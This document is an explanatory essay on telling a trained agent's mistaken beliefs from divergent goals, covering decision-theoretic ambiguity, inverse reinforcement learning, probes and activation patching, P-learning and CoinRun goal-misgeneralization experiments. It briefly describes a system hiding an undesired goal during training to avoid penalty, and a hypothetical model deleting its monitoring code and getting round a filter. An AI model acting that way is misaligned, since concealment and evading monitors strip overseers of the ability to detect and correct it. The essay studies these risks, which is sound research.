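# Telling a Trained Agent's Beliefs from Its Goals by Looking Inside the Network

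## The same behaviour, explained by a mistaken belief or by a divergent goal

Many AI agents, from game players to the language models that write software, get their behaviour from training. Designers choose a task and a way to score attempts at it, and an automatic procedure adjusts a neural network until its attempts score well. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, designers specify how such a network learns but not what it learns. So when the agent does something wrong, its code doesn't show why. The agent may be mistaken about its situation, or it may understand the situation correctly and be pursuing a goal its designers never wanted.

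A delivery robot might keep bringing a customer's parcels to a house in Elm Street after she has moved to Mill Lane. If the cause is a mistaken belief, the robot is trying to get the parcels to her but has the wrong address. If the cause is a divergent goal, the robot has her correct address, but training gave it the goal of reaching the Elm Street house.

The robot's trips alone cannot show whether it has a mistaken belief or a divergent goal. Suppose the robot scores each possible trip by what it expects the trip to achieve, and takes the trip with the highest score. A misinformed robot gives one point to any outcome in which the customer has her parcel, and it puts a 90% chance on her living in Elm Street. Elm Street then scores 0.9 and Mill Lane 0.1. A house-seeking robot gives one point to any outcome in which the parcel is at the Elm Street house. Elm Street then scores 1 and Mill Lane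 0, even if the robot puts a 90% chance on the customer living in Mill Lane, because its score doesn't depend on where she lives. Both robots always drive to Elm Street by the same roads. Theorists have proved far more general versions of this ambiguity.

People's choices can be ambiguous in the same way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) opens with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant learns her tastes from her choices. She may simply like vegetables better, or she may want to be healthy and believe that vegetables will help, in which case new information about nutrition could change what she picks.

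Some failures come from neither a mistaken belief nor a divergent goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask how often AI systems fail by pursuing an unintended goal and how often by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. A robot that ends up in Elm Street one day and in a car park the next may be failing in this incoherent way.

### Why the diagnosis matters

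The misinformed robot is easy to fix. Someone gives it the new address and finds out why it missed the change. Giving the house-seeking robot the new address doesn't help, because it already had it. Someone has to change its goal, by further training or by editing the network, and then check that the new goal is the intended one and not another similar one.

A mistaken belief and a divergent goal also carry different risks as the agent improves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted results. Better predictions would normally make such an agent less likely to blunder in unfamiliar conditions. But if the scoring is systematically biased, better predictions can make things worse, because the agent plans more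 competently towards the wrong goal. With better sensors and a better map, the misinformed robot may work out that the customer's name has gone from the door, while the house-seeking robot may find a way round the locked gate that used to keep it out. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that keep their skills in new surroundings but head for the wrong place. It suggests that, because they pursue the wrong goal competently, they might be more dangerous than agents that lose their skills.

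Good behaviour in training is weak evidence that an agent has the intended goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) compares two systems that behave identically throughout training. One does what its designers intend, and the other pursues an undesired goal but is smart enough to know that its designers will penalise it for showing this.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on how to investigate such incidents, describes an AI company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will get round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. A company that mistakes the second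 case for the first and installs only the filter will believe it has fixed a problem that remains.

### What training puts into the agent

The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. The robot's policy is a neural network that takes in camera images, a map and an order form, and outputs commands to the wheels. Two policies can produce the same actions on every input anyone has tried and still carry out radically different computations, as Barez and colleagues stress.

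The *training reward* is the score that shapes the policy. Suppose the robot earns a point whenever a customer receives a parcel. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure adjusts the network to make the actions that led to points more likely in similar situations.

An agent's *objective*, or goal, is whatever in the agent ranks outcomes and so determines what it steers towards. The misinformed robot ranks outcomes highest when the customer has her parcel, while the house-seeking robot ranks them highest when the parcel is at the Elm Street house, wherever the customer is.

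*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against inferring a network's objective from its reward. Reward changes the network during training, but the change need not make the network represent reward, let alone seek it. So although the designers rewarded the robot for deliveries to customers, it may not be pursuing those deliveries or the points themselves. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training environment is also the only red object, then selecting for reaching the goal also selects for reaching red objects. While the robot was in training, the customer lived in Elm Street, so every point for reaching her was also a point for reaching that house. Training on this reward therefore could not favour one objective over the other, even if the designers made no mistake in writing it.

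Turner's essay concerns one family of training methods, which adjust the policy directly from scored attempts, and it allows that reward *can* become an agent's objective. Others think this is common, and *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. It is safer to treat reward as one possible objective among several. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) lists reward-seeking alongside other motivations that training could favour just as strongly, such as a long-term goal that high scores help achieve, or a set of narrow goals that together happen to produce the highest score.

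The *world model* is whatever in the agent represents how things are and what its actions will lead to. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the core of a world model as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. They also warn that research communities use the term in different senses. Taken broadly, the term also covers plain facts, such as the street where a customer lives, and a "mistaken belief" is then shorthand for an error in the world model that the agent acts on.

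An *internal search* is a process inside the network that generates possible plans and compares them before the agent acts. A robot with one would predict where several routes end and take the one whose destination ranks highest, while a robot without one might only have learned to turn left at the church. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) raised the possibility that a trained network may itself be an optimizer in this way, with an objective different from the one its designers used to train it.

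Some agents keep all these parts separate by design. Ngo and colleagues use the example of PlaNet, an agent with three learned models: one estimates the current state from past observations and actions, one predicts how the state will change after an action, and one predicts the reward in a given state. At each step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward and refines its plan. In a delivery robot built this way, a false address would be in the state estimate and a wrong goal would be in the reward model. An engineer would know which model to inspect, but might not know what its learned numbers represent. Many agents, however, consist of a single network without separate models. Ngo and colleagues considered it an important open question how far those networks plan towards goals of their own.

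### Reading the network and editing it

When the robot processes an order, its network computes intermediate numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer before it outputs a command. Activations change with every order, unlike the *weights*, which are numbers set during training that then stay the same.

A *probe* is a small model that reads a chosen fact from activations. To build one, engineers might record the robot's activations on several thousand orders, label each order with the street where the customer really lives, and train a simple classifier to predict the street from the activations. If the classifier also predicts the street correctly for orders left out of its training, the activations carry information about the street.

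An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see how behaviour changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a common kind called activation patching. The engineers need two inputs that differ in one respect, say two order forms that match except that one gives Mill Lane and the other Elm Street. They run the network on both and store the activations. Then they run the Elm Street form again, but at one layer, $\ell$, they swap in the activation from the Mill Lane run. The effect of the swap is

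$$M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{Mill}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{Elm}})$$

where $a_\ell$ is the activation at that layer and $M$ is some number that summarises the output, such as how strongly the robot favours the turn towards Mill Lane. A large difference means that the activation carries information that matters causally for the turn. The engineers have to repeat the run for every layer and position they want to test, which becomes expensive in a large network. Another kind of intervention, steering, adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations, often the average difference between two sorts of case.

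Probes and interventions measure different things, because a network can contain information without using it. Probing measures whether information is available in a representation, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes, but not whether the network makes causal use of it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property from language networks even where the networks could not use that property for their task.

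Suppose a probe finds Mill Lane, the customer's new address, in the robot's activations while the robot is on its way to Elm Street. The robot may still be acting on a false belief. One part of the network might read the new address off the order form, along with everything else on the form, while the part that plans the route relies on an older record of where the customer lives. Finding the right address in the activations is therefore not enough to show that the robot has a different goal.

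Interventions come closer to showing that the network uses a piece of information, but they can leave open whether it serves as a belief or a goal. An edit that sends the robot to Mill Lane shows that the edited numbers influence the trip. The edit may have changed where the world model places the customer or which house the robot is trying to reach, and either change would produce the same trip. Barez and colleagues add that an edit can disturb several things at once, or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended pathway. They therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as enough to explain the mechanism.

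### The question

The engineers can test the two explanations by correcting the customer's file and watching where the robot drives. If it now drives to Mill Lane, the mistaken-belief explanation becomes much more plausible, although a robot whose goal was to reach whatever address is on file would do the same. If it still drives to Elm Street, it may be after the house there, or the correction may never have reached the part of the world model that the route depends on. How to read the result depends on what the correction changed inside the robot, which inspecting the network might reveal.

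The evidence therefore includes what an agent does when someone alters the facts in front of it, what probes can decode from its activations, and how its behaviour shifts when researchers edit a part of the network that they take to be a belief or a goal. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which provides further evidence. Researchers can also *resample* a language model by rerunning it from a point in a recorded transcript, often after editing the information it sees, and counting how often it takes the same action again.

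Evidence helps most where the two explanations predict different results. If engineers could find the part of the network that represents where the customer lives, and change only that part, the misinformed robot would turn towards Mill Lane and the house-seeking robot would carry on to Elm Street. In a real network, it is hard to find such a part and to know that it is the right one.

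## What an agent's choices can and cannot reveal

The misinformed robot and the house-seeking robot drive to the same street, although they have different beliefs and goals. Decision theory shows that for every agent that weighs outcomes by their probability, infinitely many other possible agents, with different probabilities and values, would make all the same choices.

### Trading probability against value

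Suppose an agent has to go left or right to look for a coin, which lies on one side or the other. Let $s$ be the state of the world, here the side where the coin lies, and let $a$ be the agent's act. The agent gives each state a probability $p(s)$. Its objective assigns a number $u(s,a)$, the *utility*, to the result of doing $a$ in state $s$. The agent's score for an act is the expected utility,

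$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a),$$

and it takes the act with the highest score.

Now pick any other probabilities $q(s)$ with the same support, meaning that they are above zero in the same states as $p(s)$, and rescale the utilities to compensate:

$$u'(s,a) = u(s,a)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

Multiplying $u'(s,a)$ by $q(s)$ cancels the denominator, so $q(s)\,u'(s,a) = p(s)\,u(s,a)$ in every state. Summing over states then gives every act the same score as before, so an agent with $q$ and $u'$ ranks acts exactly as the original agent does.

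| | Chance that the coin is on the right | Value of a coin found on the right | Value of a coin found on the left | Score for going right | Score for going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agent | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Choosy agent | 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

The confident agent thinks the coin is probably on the right and values it equally on either side. The choosy agent thinks the odds are even but values a coin on the right nine times as much as one on the left. The formula gives its values as $10 \times 0.9/0.5 = 18$ for the right and $10 \times 0.1/0.5 = 2$ for the left. Going to the wrong side is worth nothing to either agent.

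Suppose the designers wanted an agent that collects any coin, and coins appear equally often on both sides. Both agents go right every time, but the confident agent has the intended goal and a mistaken belief, while the choosy agent has an accurate belief and a goal the designers didn't intend.

New evidence doesn't help tell the two agents apart if both update by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood of the evidence in that state, then scales the results to add up to one. Suppose a sensor lights up 81% of the time when the coin is on the left and 3% of the time when it is on the right. When the light comes on, the confident agent gets $0.9 \times 0.03 = 0.027$ for the right and $0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.081$ for the left, so its probability for the right falls from 90% to 25%. It now scores going right at 2.5 and going left at 7.5. The choosy agent's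 probability for the right falls from 50% to about 3.6%, and it scores going right at about 0.64 and going left at about 1.93. Both agents go left, and both score left exactly three times as high as right.

This holds for any evidence $e$. If $L(e\mid s)$ is the likelihood of the evidence in state $s$, then

$$\sum_s q(s\mid e)\,u'(s,a)=\frac{1}{Q(e)}\sum_s q(s)\,L(e\mid s)\,u(s,a)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}=\frac{P(e)}{Q(e)}\sum_s p(s\mid e)\,u(s,a),$$

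where $P(e)$ and $Q(e)$ are the probabilities that the two agents gave to seeing the evidence at all. The fraction $P(e)/Q(e)$ is the same for every act, so it can't change the ranking. The proof does need the agents to agree on how likely the evidence is in each state, and it needs the evidence to leave their values alone.

This limits what engineers can learn by correcting the delivery robot's file. The correction can distinguish the misinformed robot from the house-seeking robot, but not from its own rescaled twin. The misinformed robot gives Elm Street a 90% chance of being the customer's address. The twin gives each street a 50% chance, but assigns 1.8 points to reaching the customer if she lives in Elm Street and 0.2 points if she lives in Mill Lane. Both robots drive to Elm Street before the correction and to Mill Lane afterwards.

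### Requiring the same value in every state

Observers can rule out the choosy agent if they assume that a coin has the same value, $c$, wherever the agent finds it. Using lotteries with known odds, they would find that the agent values going right nine times as much as going left, because it is indifferent between going left and a lottery that gives it a one-in-nine chance to go right and otherwise nothing. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to the coin being on the right, then $qc = 9(1-q)c$. The $c$ cancels, so $q = 0.9$.

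The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. An agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. As *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* explains, the probabilities are unique only on the implicit assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state, and the axioms don't imply this. They require the agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state, but the choosy agent meets this requirement, because it prefers a coin to no coin on both sides. No choice could show that the assumption is false, so nobody can tell from the agent's choices whether Savage's probabilities are its real beliefs, even if it has beliefs in the form of probabilities and satisfies every axiom.

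The assumption that value is the same everywhere often seems harmless with money or coins, but with a trained agent it comes close to assuming the answer. Training may have attached value to one side of a room or to one particular house, and an observer who makes this assumption rules that out before looking.

Some theorists have tried to do without the assumption. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler gave axioms for preferences in which a prize's value depends on the event. The probabilities were then no longer unique, and Karni and Schmeidler offered an economic reason for selecting one set. In *State-dependent utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) proved that observers can elicit a unique utility for each state by using hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state.

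In the coin example, such an experiment might let the agent choose whether the coin is placed on the right or the left, with the agent certain to collect it either way. The confident agent would be indifferent, and the choosy agent would choose the right. The probabilities each agent assigns to the two sides would not affect its choice, because the experiment sets the side. But this works only if the agent believes that the experiment sets the side, and engineers would need some way to check that belief.

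The confident agent and the choosy agent could still differ on the inside. *Realism and representations in decision theory* treats some pairs of probabilities and utilities as psychologically different even though they determine the same preferences. Whether we could tell such pairs apart by looking inside a network depends on what makes a component a belief or a goal.

### What more observations can settle

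Much of the uncertainty in practice is milder than this, and comes from having watched the agent in too few situations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour in a known environment. In a single environment, infinitely many reward functions may make the observed behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the causes of this ambiguity that more observation can remove from those it cannot.

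*Representational unidentifiability* refers to differences between reward functions that never affect behaviour. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states acts exactly like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second list only changes the zero point and the units. The term also covers an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. Any behaviour is optimal for that agent, so no behaviour can rule out the possibility that its reward is constant.

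*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions that really differ both fit what the observer has seen so far. Amin and Singh's example is an agent in a grid of squares that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows it. By moving the walls, the experimenter can find out that y is rewarding, and that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

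An experimenter with complete control over where each action leads can recover all the rewards to any desired precision. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates each time. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and gambling between the best and worst states. If it switches to the gamble when the chance of the best state reaches 30%, the state's reward lies 30% of the way from the worst reward to the best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

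Amin and Singh also tried a weaker experimenter, who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to exclude as many of the remaining reward functions as possible narrowed them down effectively.

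These methods assume that the agent acts optimally in an environment that the experimenter knows, which in effect requires the agent to know it too. If the gamble offers a 30% chance of winning but the agent believes the chance is 60%, the experimenter will infer the wrong reward. Likewise, an observer who assumes that the delivery robot knows where the customer lives will conclude from its trips that it values the house in Elm Street. Inverse reinforcement learning can identify the agent's goal because it assumes that the agent has no mistaken beliefs.

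### Why simplicity is not enough

If the observer doesn't assume that the agent behaves optimally, they have to work out how it gets from its reward to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for humans, who depart from rationality in systematic ways. They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $f$, which maps the reward function to a policy, $\pi = f(R)$. The planner covers all of the person's rationality and irrationality, including the effects of any false beliefs. The misinformed robot and the house-seeking robot are two ways of splitting the same policy, the first with a faulty planner and the second with a faultless one.

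Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the environment and the agent's policy $\pi$ completely, so watching the agent would add nothing. Even then, every reward function $R$ fits, because some planner ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$. An assistant that tries to serve a person's reward function without knowing it therefore has no good guarantee. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function for which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

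Scientists who face many theories that fit the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then describe three ways of splitting the policy that are absurd but very short:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner just carries out the policy.
- The agent gets a point for each action that the policy prescribes, and its planner picks whatever earns the most at once.
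- The agent loses a point for each action that the policy prescribes, and its planner picks whatever earns the least at once.

The proof that these pairs are short starts from any planner and reward function that fit the policy. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. So each absurd pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.

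A more troubling result is that a goal and its opposite can produce the same policy. For any planner $f$, define a reversed planner $-f$ that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $(-f)(R) = f(-R)$. Then $(-f)(-R) = f(R)$, so the reversed planner with the reversed reward produces the same policy as the original pair. A competent robot that wants the customer to have her parcels therefore behaves exactly like one that wants to keep them from her but plans so badly that it always delivers them. Describing the reversed pair takes only a few extra symbols, so preferring the simpler explanation does little to help us choose between a goal and its opposite.

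Armstrong and Mindermann's full conclusion also requires the pair that people would find reasonable to be clearly longer than the absurd ones. They argue for this but leave it as a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in another study sometimes changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that biases and preferences together contain more information than the complete policy, so some of it has to come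 from outside the policy.

One reply is that something can contain more information without taking longer to describe. The laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe determine what would have happened in other circumstances, which a record of events does not, yet they may still be the shortest way to generate that record. Similarly, a person's true planner and reward function might be the shortest way to generate their policy. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they are built from the policy, and a preference for simplicity would pick the true pair. Critics add that the argument against simplicity would also rule it out as a guide in physics, which has absurd pairs of its own, such as starting conditions that list the whole history of the universe together with laws that do nothing. Few people accept that conclusion.

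This reply does weaken the conjecture, but the analogy with physics fails because the theories are used for different purposes. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no data can shift the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions, and that either works equally well for prediction. But the choice matters a great deal to an assistant acting on somebody's behalf, because serving a goal and serving its opposite lead to opposite actions. Under a strict preference for simplicity, a difference of a few symbols could be enough to favour one theory strongly. If each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, then ten bits favour the shorter one by about a thousand to one. However, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only limits the difference in length, and does not establish that the true goal belongs to the shorter pair.

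People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they didn't get from observation alone. Engineers who diagnose a robot from its trips rely on such assumptions when they find it more plausible that the robot has an old address than that its goal is to reach one particular house.

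### Recovering a world model when the goals are known

Observers can infer much more about an agent's beliefs from its choices if they know its goals. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) derives a world model from a policy and its goals.

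The agent receives its goals as explicit instructions, such as "reach the gate, push it, then come back to the gate". A goal's *depth* is the number of steps it contains. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any policy could achieve. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. The agent always sees the current state in full and can get from any state to any other.

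In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose pushing a sticky gate opens it 70% of the time. The experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals for its next ten pushes: that the gate opens at most $r$ times, or that it opens more than $r$ times. With $r = 6$, a perfect agent pursues "more than six", which has a 65% chance of coming true. With $r = 7$, it switches to "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. The median number of openings is therefore seven, so the probability that a push opens the gate is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes narrow this range. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens it.

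Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a full set of estimates $\hat P$ of the true probabilities $P$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose an event has a 50% chance and an agent always reaches at least 90% of the best possible success rate. Goals of depth 101 then give an estimate of the event's probability with an error of at most about 0.075. Deep enough goals make the estimate as accurate as one likes, even when the success rate is poor, as long as it stays above zero. But Richens and colleagues prove that for agents that care only about the very next state, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the probabilities.

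They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the trained agents failed completely at some goals. This violated the competence assumption, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The procedure recovers how the environment works. Richens and colleagues say they do not aim to recover the subjective world model that the agent uses to generate its actions. The competence assumption rules out serious mistakes about the consequences of the agent's actions, because an agent that made them couldn't succeed at so many goals. The theorem also leaves out facts that the agent can't see, such as the customer's current address.

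They do describe a change that would bring in subjective beliefs, which is to assume that the agent does well according to its own world model rather than in the real environment. The same procedure then returns that model, including its mistakes. But this assumes that the agent has a world model and is using it to pursue the goal in its instructions. If an agent is told to open the gate more often but prefers to keep it shut, its bets will make it seem to have odd beliefs about gates.

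#### Predicting choices in new conditions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict an agent's choices outside the environment where it was trained. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer has data on that utility, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effect of each of its decisions in the training environment. Even these assumptions do not always determine what the agent will choose in other environments.

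One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two different causal models fit everything in the training data. Under both, treatment 1 succeeds for three patients in five and treatment 0 for two in five. The AI then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. For these patients, treatment 1 succeeds for four in five and treatment 0 for one in five under one model. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds for two in five and treatment 0 for four in five. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has seen all its training behaviour still can't say which treatment it will choose, because that behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned.

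In other cases the data do exclude some decisions. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for when this is possible. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in training. They also show that data from several training environments narrow the prediction. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't exclude any decisions.

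They then consider the divergent-goal explanation, in which the agent pursues a substitute for the intended utility. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to the intended utility, the observer can't conclude anything about the agent's choices in new conditions. Partial knowledge of the relation allows a limited conclusion. In the medical case, if the observer knows that the AI's substitute indicates health at least 90% of the time that the intended measure does, then the AI's expected utility for treatment 1, minus that for treatment 0, can't be lower than −0.64. The lower limit is −0.4 when the observer knows the utility exactly, and −1, the lowest possible value, when the observer knows nothing about the substitute.

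#### P-learning

Many agents learn an *action value*, written $Q$, for each action in each state. This is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. An engineer can read these values from the network's output, which reveals more than the agent's choices alone. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) ask when action values contain a complete model of the environment.

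With a single goal they may not. In a maze with one rewarded exit and no randomness, the best achievable value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit. If two squares are equally far away, the value of an action doesn't show which of them it leads to. Other goals can remove the ambiguity, because the action values for each goal $g$ have to satisfy their own version of the Bellman equation,

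$$Q_g(s,a)=\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r_g(s')+\gamma V_g(s')\big].$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, $r_g$ is the reward under goal $g$, $V_g$ is the value of continuing from $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

Suppose an agent has an action that can lead to square A, B or C. Under one goal, the squares are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the agent values the action at 0.75. The probability of A must then be 0.5, but B and C could split the remaining 0.5 in any proportion. Under another goal, the squares are worth 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the agent values the action at 0.65. The probability of B must then be 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for C.

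*P-learning*, introduced by Letcher and colleagues, does this on a larger scale. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts action values until they fit the environment, whereas P-learning keeps the action values fixed and adjusts a guessed world model until both sides of the Bellman equation agree. If the agent's goals allow more than one world model to fit its action values, the result still depends on the initial guess. If they allow only one, P-learning finds it, and that model is the true one if the action values are exact.

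The number of goals needed to identify the agent's model depends on the environment. If there are finitely many states and no randomness, one goal is enough for almost every possible reward function. The maze with a single exit is an exception, but adding a little random noise to its rewards would break the ties. If actions have random results, as many goals as states are enough for almost every choice of rewards, and fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. Using many policies and discount rates with one goal can't always replace using more goals, since Letcher and colleagues construct environments in which no such combination identifies the model.

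In the experiments, recovering an agent's world model took surprisingly few goals. In FourRooms, a small grid world, 1 goal was enough for nearly perfect recovery when moves were reliable, 4 when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. Another agent was trained to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using only four target positions for the fingertip. Its action values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the world model that P-learning extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model did almost as well as possible on goals the agent had never seen, including one that specified how fast the joints should turn.

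An experiment with MountainCar, in which a car has to get out of a valley, comes closest to separating beliefs from goals. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain speeds, and used P-learning to extract a world model from each. The two models were nearly the same despite the agents' different goals. They even shared errors, and were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Because Letcher and colleagues used P-learning on both agents, those errors could come from either the agents or the method.

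P-learning doesn't cover agents that learn no action values, or environments that the agent sees only in part. It also needs the rewards $r_g$ as an input, and the coin example shows that different rewards can lead to different conclusions about the agent's beliefs. Suppose an engineer reads action values of 9 for going right and 1 for going left. If a coin is worth 10 anywhere, the agent's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If it is worth 18 on the right and 2 on the left, they are 0.5 and 0.5. Some wrong payoffs can be ruled out. For example, 18 and 10 would imply probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, which do not add up to one. But every set of payoffs in the rescaled family passes that check. Letcher and colleagues know the payoffs because they trained the action values on them, but engineers who suspect an agent of pursuing some other goal don't know its payoffs.

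## Experiments on agents that fail when their environment changes

An agent trained with a correct reward can still fail when its environment changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In *capability misgeneralization*, the agent loses the competence it showed in training. For example, their conference slides describe a game-playing agent that fails because a change in contrast corrupts what it sees. In *goal misgeneralization*, which the paper was the first to demonstrate experimentally, the agent stays competent but acts towards something other than the intended goal.

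Both terms describe behaviour. An agent can head competently for the wrong place because it has an unintended goal, or because it has the intended goal and a false belief, so each experiment has two possible explanations.

The agents played games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels and saw only the screen's pixels. Its network had no memory of earlier frames, so anything it believed about a level had to come from the current frame or its weights.

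### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, Langosco and colleagues put it in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

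Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer. Even an agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often agents hit an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end hit a visible coin slightly more often than an invisible one, which suggests that seeing it had some effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that did have memory. Their agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

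Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to "move right" instead of "move to the coin". But they also suggest in their introduction that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". In that case, the agent would want the coin but fail to notice it while passing, and would mistakenly believe it was at the end as usual.

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) used tools from an earlier study of a CoinRun agent to find *features*, patterns of activation in the network that respond to particular things on the screen. In the original game, one feature clearly detected coins. When the coin was placed at random, several features detected coins along with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the coin generally no longer raised the network's estimate of future reward. jbkjr and Langosco thought that how the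 network detects coins depends on the context, but called the results somewhat inconclusive.

Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier study, replied that the coin could have lost its influence in two ways. The network might fail to register the coin, in which case the coin feature would activate less. Or it might still register the coin, with the feature activating as before, but give it less weight in the estimate. Hilton guessed that both were happening and suggested checking.

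The extra levels in the 2% remedy could have taught the network either to recognise coins anywhere or to pursue them, so the remedy's success doesn't show which of these the original agent lacked. A better behavioural test would put the usual end wall in the middle of a level, leave a way over it, and place a coin beside it on a ledge that takes a short detour to reach. An agent that recognises coins only in familiar surroundings should make the detour, while one whose goal is just to go right should climb over the wall.

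### The actor and the critic

The networks in these experiments have two outputs. The *actor* chooses the next action. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. The agent doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose actions, so the actor can choose actions that lead to situations where that estimate is low.

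Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They then made the end wall permeable. The actor reached the wall in 114 runs and walked straight through every time, although in a typical run the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An actor steering towards whatever the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

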